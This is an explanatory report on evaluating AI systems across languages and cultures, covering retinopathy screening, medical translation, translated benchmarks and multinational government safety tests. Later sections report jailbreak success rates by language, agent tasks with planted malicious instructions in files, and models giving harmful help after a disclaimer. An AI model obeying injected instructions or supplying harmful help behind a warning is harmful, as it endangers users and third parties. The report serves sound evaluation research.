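Only 50.7% of the system's positive results for severe disease were right, because just 3.7% of patients had it. The formula for positive predictive value gives almost exactly the same figure, and it gives about 21% for a population where 1% have severe disease, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. Brant and colleagues chose to accept false alarms to miss fewer cases, and they note that each institution may need a different balance.

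The tool could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. The tool failed on 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 and on 14.9% of the rest. About a third of the patients were over 60. If two thirds had been, and the rates for each age group had stayed the same, the tool would have failed on roughly 27% of all photographs. The increase would come from the different mix of patients, and a clinic could predict it from its patients' ages.

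The care patients received around the tool matters for interpreting these numbers. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils with drops if none was readable. At the vision centres, technicians examined patients' eyes and an ophthalmologist reviewed the cases remotely. At the large hospitals, ophthalmologists examined everyone. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the tool without a full examination.

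The United Nations panel says the programme, together with the existing care network, has saved thousands of people from preventable blindness. That may well be true, since treatment greatly reduces the risk, but Brant and colleagues counted referrals and did not follow patients to treatment or measure their sight. Their figure of at least 22,200 people referred with severe disease is a projection that applies the 3.7% rate to 600,000 patients. Several of these researchers work for Google or its sister company Verily, which developed the tool with Aravind's help.

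### What the two countries show together

About a fifth of the photographs were unreadable in each country. In the Thai clinics, patients with unreadable photographs had to go to another clinic, at least until the team changed the procedure. At many of the Indian sites, an ophthalmologist was already reviewing the patient's case. The same technical failure can therefore be a nuisance in one health system and a barrier to care in another. Brant and colleagues still regard unreadable images as a significant burden on patients.

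The two studies establish that whether screening helps people depends on much besides accuracy on readable images. They don't show that India's care network explains its success, or that the lack of one explains Thailand's difficulties. Beede and colleagues watched nurses and asked about their work, while Brant and colleagues graded photographs afterwards. Nobody measured waiting times in Tamil Nadu in a way that would allow a comparison, and neither study compared sites with and without specialist support. The Indian data also continue until 2023, by which time the developers had had years to learn from earlier problems.

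Conditions can also differ between clinics in the same country. MDedge reported on US clinics where 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% in specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while a trained photographer took them in the specialist clinics. A hospital director in Bangkok might learn more from a clinic abroad with similar staff than from a specialist centre across the city.

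### Medical translation into Amharic and Tigrinya

A system that works in one place can fail in another because of language, even when the task and the software are the same. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to turn English medical sentences into Amharic and Tigrinya, two related languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Both are lower-resourced, meaning they have little machine-readable text for training and testing AI. For each language, they took 250 sentences from public health information and 250 from the discharge notes a Boston hospital gives patients. Native speakers rated the translations, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

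In the Tigrinya translations, smallpox became syphilis and gonorrhoea became diabetes, errors that the United Nations panel cites as potentially life-threatening. In a sentence telling patients what they had received, intravenous antibiotics became intravenous insecticide. Some of the Amharic errors were just as bad. One translation left out the drug's name from an instruction to take amoxicillin twice a day, and another turned a plan to "wean down" a medicine into a plan to cut off breasts.

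The translations failed to preserve the meaning in 46.6% of the hospital sentences and 38.5% of the public health sentences. The researchers deliberately chose sentences that would show a wide range of errors, including some whose meaning had changed a great deal when translated back into English, so these figures don't estimate how often Google Translate goes wrong in ordinary use. The panel repeats the worst examples without mentioning this selection. Even so, some errors were worryingly consistent, with "antibiotic" repeatedly translated as "insecticide".

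A good result in one language may not carry over to a related one. In a pilot study, only 6% of the Arabic translations were inadequate, and Arabic belongs to the same language family as Amharic and Tigrinya. The researchers therefore tried translating from English into Arabic first and then into Amharic or Tigrinya. They also tried having a language model simplify the English beforehand. Each method removed some errors. Going through Arabic cut the share of high-risk translations of hospital notes into Tigrinya by 6.8 percentage points. But neither method removed the mistaken reference to insecticide, apparently because the translation system lacked the right word. The language model also added mistakes, such as turning an unspecified "stump" into the remaining part of a hand.

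The study's own results may not apply elsewhere. Its hospital notes come from Boston, and an Ethiopian doctor might write different ones. Some errors involved American habits, such as a warning about gaining 5 pounds that became a warning about 5 kilograms. Google may also have improved the service since the study. A hospital in Addis Ababa could use the list of errors to decide what to check, but it would need to test its own sentences to estimate how often those errors occur there.

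### Language models in clinics and schools

Some recent trials outside rich countries have succeeded. The United Nations panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that gave them clinical support by translating to and from Kinyarwanda, the national language. It also reports that similar support in English improved outcomes in Kenya. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, is a member of the panel.

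These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the Kinyarwanda tool makes patients healthier. Health workers' approval doesn't show that patients recover, and the Kenyan work did not test the translation step. The Tigrinya findings are a reason to test that step separately. The panel lists reliable translation, along with clinical capacity and follow-up care, among the conditions under which medical AI has brought measurable benefits.

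The panel also mentions an AI assistant in a national health application that was 93% accurate in the first assessment of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. The panel's source is a trade article about an assistant built by the Russian company Sber. The result is consistent with the idea that local adaptation helps, but a trade article about a company's product is weak evidence.

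Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly a thousand secondary pupils learning mathematics in schools in Türkiye. According to the United Nations panel's summary, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, while those with an AI tutor designed to give hints and lead them through the reasoning did 127% better. The pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot later underperformed, a harm that the tutor's design reduced.

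If the researchers had stopped after the practice session, they would have recorded a large success for both tools. The ordinary chatbot's answers helped pupils finish the exercises, but pupils seem to have relied on them instead of working the problems out themselves. A benchmark of how well a model solves equations could not have predicted the harm, which came from how pupils used the answers. The trial doesn't show what would happen in Nigeria or Peru, where lessons and examinations differ, but it gives schools there a good reason to test pupils again after taking the chatbot away.

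Chatbots can also perform worse with patients than in laboratory tests. In tests without real users, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When volunteers described a problem in their own words, the results were worse than with a Google search. The chatbots' performance depended partly on how the volunteers asked, which probably varies with education, language and how people are used to talking to doctors.

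### What to test again

Local testing does not need to repeat everything. If the only change is how common a disease is, a clinic can recalculate the positive predictive value using its own local rate. Bad results also tend to apply elsewhere more reliably than good ones. A translation system that lacks the Tigrinya word for antibiotics will lack it in every clinic, but a system that knows the word may still fail for other reasons.

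Sensitivity and specificity need to be tested again when the patients, equipment or operators differ noticeably from those in the original study. Each language needs its own test, with a judge who knows both the language and the subject, though equal scores in two languages may not mean the same thing. Each kind of text also needs its own test, because results differed so much between the hospital notes and the public health sentences. Where the right answer depends on law or custom, someone local has to supply it. Somebody also has to observe how long people wait, whether staff follow or ignore the output, and whether patients who need treatment can get it.

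That last group of checks is the main reason to test the whole deployed system and not only the model. A change in the staff or their procedures can alter the result while the model stays the same. In Thailand, a new rule about who looks at unreadable photographs spared patients a journey, but a test of the model would have given the same score before and after the change.

There are serious objections to testing each complete system where it is used. One model may sit inside thousands of products, and nobody can test every combination of product, clinic and language. A result for one clinic's complete system may be of little use to another clinic because it depends on so many local details. And some faults, such as a tendency to help with dangerous requests, come mostly from the model, so having every hospital look for them separately would waste effort.

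The objections are good reasons to test the model once, centrally, and publish the results in enough detail for others to reuse, but they don't show that a central test is enough. A hospital can start from the central result and concentrate its own testing on whatever differs locally. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, did this in India, where they validated an eye-screening tool at public health centres before putting it into use.

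Some local checks take much less work than others. Measuring sensitivity for a rare disease requires examining many people, because only those who have the disease count towards it. Brant and colleagues' 4,537 photographs included only 146 severe cases, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. Where 2% of people are ill, a clinic would have to examine about 5,000 to find 100 cases. But 400 photographs are enough to estimate the share of unreadable images to within about four percentage points, and a nurse can time the internet connection in one morning to see whether it is too slow.

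These checks have to continue after the system is in use. Brant and colleagues point out that cameras drift out of calibration, patient populations change, and updates meant to improve a model can make it worse. A clinic that tested its tool carefully in 2023 may find that the results no longer hold in 2026.

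## Making a test mean the same thing in every language and culture

A hospital that tests a chatbot in Spanish and in Tamil gets two scores, and people will compare them. The comparison is fair only if the test has measurement equivalence, which means that two people or systems with the same underlying ability or trait have the same chance of each score, whatever their group or language. In symbols:

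P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

X is the score on a question and x is any value it can take. θ is the ability or trait, g is the group or language, and the vertical bar means "given". If the equation holds, knowing the test's language does not help predict a model's score once its ability is known.

An equivalent test can still produce different average scores across languages. A model may be worse at arithmetic in Telugu than in English, and a good test should show that. The test is not equivalent if a model that is equally able in both languages scores higher or lower in one because of something in the question.

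### How translation can break a question

Suppose an English test asks, "How many days are there in a fortnight?" The answer is 14, and the only hard part is knowing the word. A Spanish translator might write "dos semanas" (two weeks), which reduces the question to multiplying seven by two. The translator might instead choose "quincena", the nearest single word. But a quincena is strictly fifteen days, so a model with excellent Spanish would answer 15 and be marked wrong.

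The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, puts a number on the first kind of damage:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If "dos semanas" lowers b by 2 while θ stays the same, the chance rises to 88%. The "quincena" version is worse, and the formula cannot describe it, because better Spanish makes a correct mark less likely.

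*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) looked for shifts like this in two well-known tests translated from English. One has school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The other, Global MMLU, which the study used in seven languages, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to business. About 100 models answered each test.

A low score in Swahili may reflect the models' weaker Swahili rather than faulty questions. Dhar and colleagues therefore took the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages and used them as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then checked whether each remaining question was still unusually hard or easy.

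On average, 48% of the mathematics questions checked and 32% of the general ones had shifted significantly. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. For the questions that had shifted, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by about 38 percentage points, as much as in the fortnight example. Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than questions on business or the humanities.

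The method cannot detect a translation that makes every question harder by the same amount, because the anchors would shift too and the added difficulty would look like lower ability. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the much larger models that most people use.

Faulty questions probably do less harm when a buyer only wants to rank models within one language, because every model answers the same faulty questions. It is much riskier to conclude that a model is equally good in Swahili and English because it scores 70% in both.

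### Translating, adapting or writing locally

People who need a test for a new place can translate an existing one, adapt it or write their own.

Translation is the cheapest method. Software or a translator converts each question, and someone compares a sample with the original. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) used Microsoft's translation service on psychological questionnaires to test models in eight languages, and two of its researchers cross-checked a sample. This kind of check shows whether a translation is faithful, but a faithful translation can still be easier or harder than the original question. Scores may therefore not be comparable across languages, even though every question has a counterpart in each one.

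Translation can also take more work than it seems. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks and describes one project that began with an error rate of 71% in Bengali. Its makers reduced this to 12% by adding a language model to rewrite the text and people to correct it. The makers of another benchmark found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and altered some of the rest without saying so, which is a problem for a safety test.

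To adapt a test, reviewers go through it question by question, remove what makes no sense locally, replace names and institutions, and add what is missing. Then they translate the result and check it. For a project in 28 languages, the organisers paid professionals between 19 and 54 dollars an hour to rewrite prompts so that they worked in each culture. Only the unchanged questions remain roughly comparable with the original.

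Even light adaptation makes a test slightly different in each language. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, reviewed 720 translated prompts and replaced 28, including five of 60 in Tamil but only one of 60 in Gujarati. If a prompt could not be translated at all, it was left out of that language's set. Adaptation can also be superficial. Mustafa and Wu criticise a dataset that replaced American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers but kept the Western list of harms.

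Organisers who want a test written locally have to find people who know the place, agree with them on what to measure, collect their questions and have others review them. For one benchmark, thirty Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 questions on topics like good manners during a power cut. A hate speech dataset in 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions. Local tests fit their setting best, but their scores cannot be compared directly with scores from other places.

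Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 25 mix the methods. Eight contain only locally written material, two are entirely translated, and two are entirely machine-generated.

The better a test fits one place, the harder it is to compare its scores with those from another, because tailoring the test means replacing shared questions with local ones. A question about power cuts in Dhaka, for example, would be of little use for testing how a chatbot behaves in Oslo. But a translated test can fit a place badly and still not give comparable scores.

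Test designers can reduce the trade-off by putting the same core questions in every version, checking that they work the same way across languages, and reporting results on local questions separately. The core questions would probably lean towards subjects that translate well, such as science, so a high score on them would be weak evidence that a chatbot understands local insults.

### When a translated test can stand in for a local one

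In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) measured how much a user loses by relying on translated tests. They gave 29 models a machine-translated version of MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Global MMLU is based on, in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They also gave the models tests that people had written in those languages, and made seven comparisons between the two kinds of test.

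The translated test's model rankings most closely matched those from Skolprov, a set of questions from Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. The two tests ranked roughly 94% of model pairs in the same order and had the same top five. For SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events, agreement with the translated test was about 75% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

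Strong models tend to do well on everything, so some of this agreement is uninformative. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score helped predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons. The evidence was fragile for the Danish citizenship test and a small set of Estonian exam questions, and the translated score did not significantly improve the prediction for SwedishFacts.

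Translation does not always fail when the subject is local, since the translated test remained useful for predicting results on a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz, much of which concerns Norwegian culture. SwedishFacts was also the only test on which models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and Thellmann and colleagues could not separate the effect of this format from that of the Swedish content. Still, an education ministry in the region could reasonably use a translated test to choose an AI chemistry tutor, though it would do better to write its own test for local history.

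### The Indian version of BBQ

*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) is one of the more thorough adaptations of BBQ, the American bias test that leaves out caste. To find out which stereotypes people in India hold, the researchers first collected 241 responses to an open online form. They kept the stereotypes that at least three people mentioned and added others from published research. After looking for news or academic evidence of each one, they had 307.

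They then went through BBQ's templates, the short stories into which the test inserts different groups. They removed 16, including one based on the stereotype that Jewish people are greedy, which they judged to be uncommon in India. They kept 164 unchanged and edited 20, for example replacing several Arab nationalities with Pakistanis in a story about a bombing. They also wrote 139 new templates, including 25 about caste and 41 about the region a person comes from. Two reviewers had to approve each new template.

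Software translated the English questions into seven Indian languages and then back into English. Where the two English versions differed too much, a speaker of the language corrected the translation. The finished test has 49,108 questions in each of eight languages.

Tomar and colleagues tried it on five open models. Most bias scores were higher than on the original BBQ, even in English. The disability bias score for Meta's Llama model rose from 0.11 to 0.33, where zero means no bias.

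The Indian setting may not explain all of the increase by exposing prejudice that the American test had missed. The disability category contains no new templates, and 21 of its 25 are unchanged. The researchers also added more groups, varied the wording of the "unknown" answer and paired each story with more questions, and some of the increase may come from these changes. Comparing only the unchanged stories, with identical questions and answer options, would show how much.

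Sarvam, an Indian model, showed almost no bias on the original BBQ when the story left the answer open, but did show bias on the new version. Tomar and colleagues suspect that BBQ was in the model's training data. If so, its original score can't be compared with other scores, and new questions would have been worth writing even without a cultural reason.

### Hindi prompts on hate and sexual crime

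MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, already had Hindi prompts from a commercial supplier when it asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to produce more. According to Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), the supplier's hate prompts were clearly translations from American English. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hatred in India, and the language was too formal.

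Tattle brought together 24 Hindi-speaking experts, including journalists, social workers and psychologists, for six online workshops in September and October 2024. It paid them for each workshop and offered psychological support because the work was distressing. The project produced 1,001 prompts on hate. The experts wrote 359 of these, Tattle's staff built 223 from stereotypes the experts described, and the other 419 came from templates. The project also produced 1,013 prompts on sex-related crimes, and the experts wrote 493 of them.

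The second topic was hard to define. Marital rape is not an offence in India, so a strictly legal definition would have excluded it. Tattle told the experts to include any act they believed was or should be a crime there. MLCommons did not treat facts about a crime as unsafe. The experts objected that Indian law forbids identifying a rape victim or revealing the sex of a foetus, and Tattle added prompts asking for such facts.

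These decisions were sensible, but they made the Hindi category different from the English one. If a model fails on 5% of the prompts in each language, it may be failing at different things. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says the prompts went into version 1.0 of its Hindi benchmark, so anyone comparing the two languages would need to know the difference.

Tattle Civic Tech suggested tying each category of harm to an international framework, such as the UN convention on discrimination against women, so that teams in different countries would at least start from the same definition. It acknowledged that the experts had no time to review each other's prompts and that the results do not represent Hindi speakers outside India. Some participants wanted more transgender and queer contributors.

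MLCommons has since come to rely even less on translation. Its pilot has more than 7,000 prompts combining text and images, for languages including Tamil, Malay and Korean. The material was developed for each culture and checked by native speakers.

### Audits of existing benchmarks

Most of the tests that dominate public comparisons of models were not built with this care. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA (OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions) and 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

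SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, of which 117 ask when a municipality was founded. All 117 came from one contributor. A model could answer all of these and know nothing else about Colombia, so counting questions by country makes the country look better covered than it is. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4% of the test concerns the Global South.

In the Arena sample, 76% of conversations were in English, the language of an estimated 26% of internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian each appeared in one conversation. Rankings based on votes in those conversations mainly reflected what English-speaking visitors liked. The sample comes from a dataset published in 2023, so the shares may have changed.

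Zahra and colleagues also scored every question from 0 to 2 on six cultural shortcomings, such as assuming a Western point of reference or leaving no room for oral knowledge. This part of the audit is much weaker. SimpleQA questions averaged 1.78 out of 12, and every question got one of those points for relying mainly on English sources. Two people checked the scoring on 52 questions, and on two of the six shortcomings they agreed less often than they would have by chance, even after discussing their differences.

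The researchers' own set of 50 questions averaged 0.64, but they designed it to show what a good score looks like. Their regional comparison is also hard to use, because it gives averages below 1 even though no question scored less than 1. The counts of countries and languages are much better evidence than the scores.

In research on Global MMLU cited by Zahra and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that 28% of the questions require culturally specific knowledge and that 84.9% of those about geography concern North America or Europe. Translating such a test into Swahili doesn't change which places it covers. The ranking of models changed when Singh and colleagues looked only at the culturally specific questions.

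Mustafa and Wu graded benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each of nine features. The 27 safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 for using locally derived categories of harm and only 0.44 for covering dialects and mixed languages. These grades are approximate, since a second reviewer gave exactly the same grade only 51% of the time. But poor coverage of dialects and mixed languages matters because many people routinely mix languages. In one study they describe, attacks on models' safeguards were 46.7% more successful when they mixed languages within a sentence than when they used only English.

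### Whether a model has values to measure

Tests of a model's cultural values usually borrow questionnaires written for people. A researcher might ask a model whether children should obey their parents, then compare its answer with survey results from Egypt and Sweden. This comparison works only if the model has something like a stable trait, the θ in the equation, that does not change with the wording. The researcher can test this by rephrasing the question or reversing the order of the answers. If the model's answer then shifts by more than the difference between the Egyptian and Swedish results, the original result depends more on the questionnaire's design than on the model's values.

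The Indian bias test gives some indirect evidence of how much wording can affect scores. Tomar and colleagues wrote some questions in two versions, one that named a group and one that used personal names suggesting it. The overall patterns were similar, but three of the five models showed noticeably more religious bias when the questions used personal names. Sarvam's score for religion in Marathi was the highest in the comparison with personal names and the lowest with group labels. Giving models a couple of worked examples also lowered the bias scores overall.

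Stereotypes are not values, and the two forms of the question differ slightly because a model given a surname has to infer the person's religion. Still, there is little reason to expect steadier answers about values, where there is no correct answer to keep a model consistent. Questionnaires can also need extra instructions. *AIPsychoBench* used a short role-playing prompt and translated it along with the questions, so a difference between Arabic and Japanese answers could come from the prompt, the questionnaire or the model. Anyone certifying that a model "holds Japanese values" would need to show that the finding holds when the wording of the prompt and the questions changes.

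### Whether a country is the right unit

Singapore has four official languages, which makes it hard to give a model a single score for the whole country. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) sent hateful remarks to six models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local creole. SeaLLM, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave hateful replies to 1.2% of the Malay remarks and 14.6% of the Tamil ones. GPT-4o mini stayed below 0.4% in every language.

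An average for Singapore would hide the risk SeaLLM poses to Tamil speakers. But the number of remarks ranged from 1,581 in Malay to 2,563 in English, so differences in the remarks may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues did not test for measurement equivalence. WildGuard, a filter that detects harmful text, had an even larger gap on a separate Singaporean benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, scoring 79 out of 100 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil.

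A test in one language does not reliably represent every country where people speak it, either. Native speakers from eight countries wrote the prompts for one Arabic safety test, but about two thirds of the 110 writers came from Egypt. A good result would therefore be stronger evidence about safety in Egypt than in Morocco.

The Indian BBQ has a similar problem. Its eight language editions contain the same stories, so a reader in Assam gets a translation of a test designed for India as a whole. This keeps scores comparable within the country but makes the test fit each region somewhat less well. A stereotype known only in one small area might never have received the three mentions it needed to be included.

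A country is a sensible unit for questions of national law. For language and custom, testers would do better to report results by language, region or community, but having fewer prompts for each group makes the results less certain. With 1,000 prompts, a tester can estimate a failure rate near 50% to within about 3 percentage points. If the tester divides the same prompts equally among 20 communities, each estimate could be off by about 14 points, so a real difference between two communities would be easy to miss.

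## What governments found when they tested the same models together

Government testing bodies have run into many of these measurement problems in their own work. Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network reported on three exercises in which several countries tested the same AI models, mainly to improve their testing methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of the third exercise as building better, shared ways to test. The models are now old, so their scores are useful mainly as evidence about the tests rather than about the systems people use today.

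### The pilot of November 2024

In the first exercise, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore checked whether they would get the same score if they gave the same test to the same model. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they gave it school mathematics problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The institutes knew that both tests were probably too easy, but that did not matter for learning how to work together.

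On the mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American team scored the model at 96.4%, the British team at 94.8% and the Singaporean team at 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to different limits on answer length and to the way their software picked the final number out of the text. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

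For the reading test, each institute chose its own instructions to see how much they affected the score. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason first, and got 82.7. None of these scores is a mistake, but a buyer who required 80 would have accepted the model based on the American score and rejected it based on the British one.

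The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages on its own. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written all its worked examples of reasoning in English, which may account for some of the gap. The institutes suggested writing examples in each language next time, with the help of native speakers.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

The second exercise was about language from the start. Singapore and Japan led it, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full paper by Vij and colleagues followed in January 2026.

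The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They started with 699 English prompts: 400 from MLCommons, 48 from a Japanese safety dataset, and 251 that tried to trick a model into breaking its instructions, which is known as jailbreaking. The prompts also covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes used software and human translators to produce more than 6,000 new prompts, which native speakers checked. Some languages got only part of the set. The Cantonese version, for example, had no prompts on crime or jailbreaking.

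Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and used a third model to judge the answers. Reviewers in the participating countries then read the answers in their own languages and recorded whether each was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Where a reviewer's verdict differed from the judging model's, the reviewer's counted.

Reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The paper does not identify which model was which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than the English results, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of them. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. When the Japanese team ran the jailbreak prompts, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The rates for the other model were 33% and 23%.

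English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the acceptability rate in English was about 8% below that of the highest-scoring other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Some of the English answers included a warning that the request might be illegal but still provided the help.

An average can hide these differences. Overall, the French and English scores were only about one percentage point apart, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of prompts about private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking. A French regulator who saw only the averages might conclude that testing in English was enough.

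Most of the differences between languages seem to come from the models. When reviewers reached different verdicts on an English answer and its counterpart in another language, the content of the answers differed in more than 80% of cases. For example, when asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, a model advised the user in English to avoid contact and tell the authorities, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour. In other cases, the reviewers applied different standards. When a prompt asked how a fictional character had disabled copyright protections, the models gave similar answers in French and English, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

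### How often the model judge and people disagreed

The automated scores had looked fairly similar across languages until people checked them. The model judge and the human reviewers disagreed in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed in no more than 5% of cases. Japanese has far more text for training AI than Telugu, so the amount of training text in a language doesn't reliably predict whether a model judge will work in it.

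The overall rate of disagreement can also understate the problem. The Japanese team published detailed counts for the 400 MLCommons prompts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 80% | 93% |
| Acceptable answers, according to the judge | 90% | 97% |

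For the second model, the judge and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability in 19 of 400 cases, or about 5%. All 19 were bad answers that the judge accepted, out of 30 bad answers in total. Most answers were acceptable, so even a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the reviewers 93% of the time. The judge also made the two models look more alike than they were, with a gap of about 7 points instead of 13.

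The judge never rejected a Japanese answer that people had accepted, so the Japanese team considered it promising as a screening tool. It would save work for anyone who only wanted to find some bad answers quickly, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that a model was safe, because it would miss about half the bad answers. In Kiswahili, by contrast, it marked as unsafe some answers that Kenyan reviewers thought acceptable.

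Disagreement most often arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough. People also disagreed about some of these answers. In one case, a model gave a disclaimer and then explained how to make fake videos of a public figure. The Canadian reviewer for Cantonese accepted the answer because the guidelines seemed to require it, but questioned the rule. Some of the judge's "errors" may therefore reflect unclear instructions, which is why the Network's first report called for more detailed grading criteria.

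The Japanese reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each answer. If this influenced them, it probably made them agree with the judge more often, so the true disagreement may be larger.

### Polite refusals and answers in another language

The institutes also wanted to know how often models refused, but polite wording made refusals difficult to count. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean and Japanese were politely indirect, as they were in Farsi. In Farsi, the judge recognised a refusal only if it came at the beginning of the answer. In the two Japanese sets of 400 answers, people counted 376 refusals and the judge counted 217. The counts do not show how many refusals the judge missed because of politeness, but a regulator who relied on the judge's count would think the models refused much less often in Japanese than they did.

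A less blunt refusal can be just as safe. When a model was asked in English whether trademark law was unfair to small creators, it corrected the user's misconceptions. In Korean, it sympathised and proposed legal aid and lower fees, but still explained that infringement was illegal. Korean reviewers often disagreed about such answers, and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. They recommended a scale with several levels instead of yes or no.

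Some answers were not in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and another model answered 42% of them entirely in Mandarin. Neither model's developer listed Cantonese as a supported language. The Japanese team reported that 62% of the outputs on the Japanese MLCommons prompts were in English. A score for "Cantonese" or "Japanese" therefore partly measures how safe the models are in English. The reviewers could accept a harmless English answer even if the person asking could not have read it.

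The exercise had other weaknesses. The reported results come from one run in each language, although the institutes had found that repeated runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin gave similar results. Most languages had few reviewers, and Farsi had only one. Some prompts still contained foreign names or references. The Farsi prompts were all written in formal Farsi, which is very different from informal Farsi, so they may not have resembled what an Iranian would type.

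### AI agents in nine languages

The third exercise, reported in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or web search. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The institutes tested a larger closed model and a smaller open one, and simulated all the tools so that the agents could do no real-world harm.

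Some tasks were plainly harmful, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. The remaining tasks were harmless but vague or risky. For example, an agent might have to post messages from a file that also contained a password. It could pass by leaving the password out or by asking the user what to do.

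The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller model passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. The two models together passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly above average, but only the larger model did better in English than its own average. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain many of the differences.

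These results are lower than the 85.1% and 73.7% from the chatbot exercise. Even the best agent result for any language was below the result for the weakest category in the earlier test. Seah and colleagues think this may indicate that agents are harder to make safe, but they warn that the two tests used different models, topics and numbers of prompts.

Incompetence also affected the two scores in opposite ways. In the chatbot test, a model could get credit for misunderstanding a dangerous request. French reviewers saw this when a model decoded a hidden question wrongly and so never answered it. In the agent test, a model failed if it tried to do a harmless task but couldn't complete it. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended this way. An incompetent but harmless agent would therefore score badly, and the pass rate alone doesn't show how many failures were dangerous.

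Translation also introduced faults. The institutes had to translate the tools as well as the tasks, and decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. If they translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. Reviewers also had to decide what counted as harmful, such as whether it was harmful to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The participants recommended settling such cases before the test. For an international test, that could mean settling them separately under each country's privacy law.

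Model judges did worse than in the chatbot exercise, although the comparison has the same weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Rates ranged from 15% to 41% across languages and tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually too lenient, and in one task they treated moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than the human reviewers, so subtracting the same amount from every language's score would not correct the errors.

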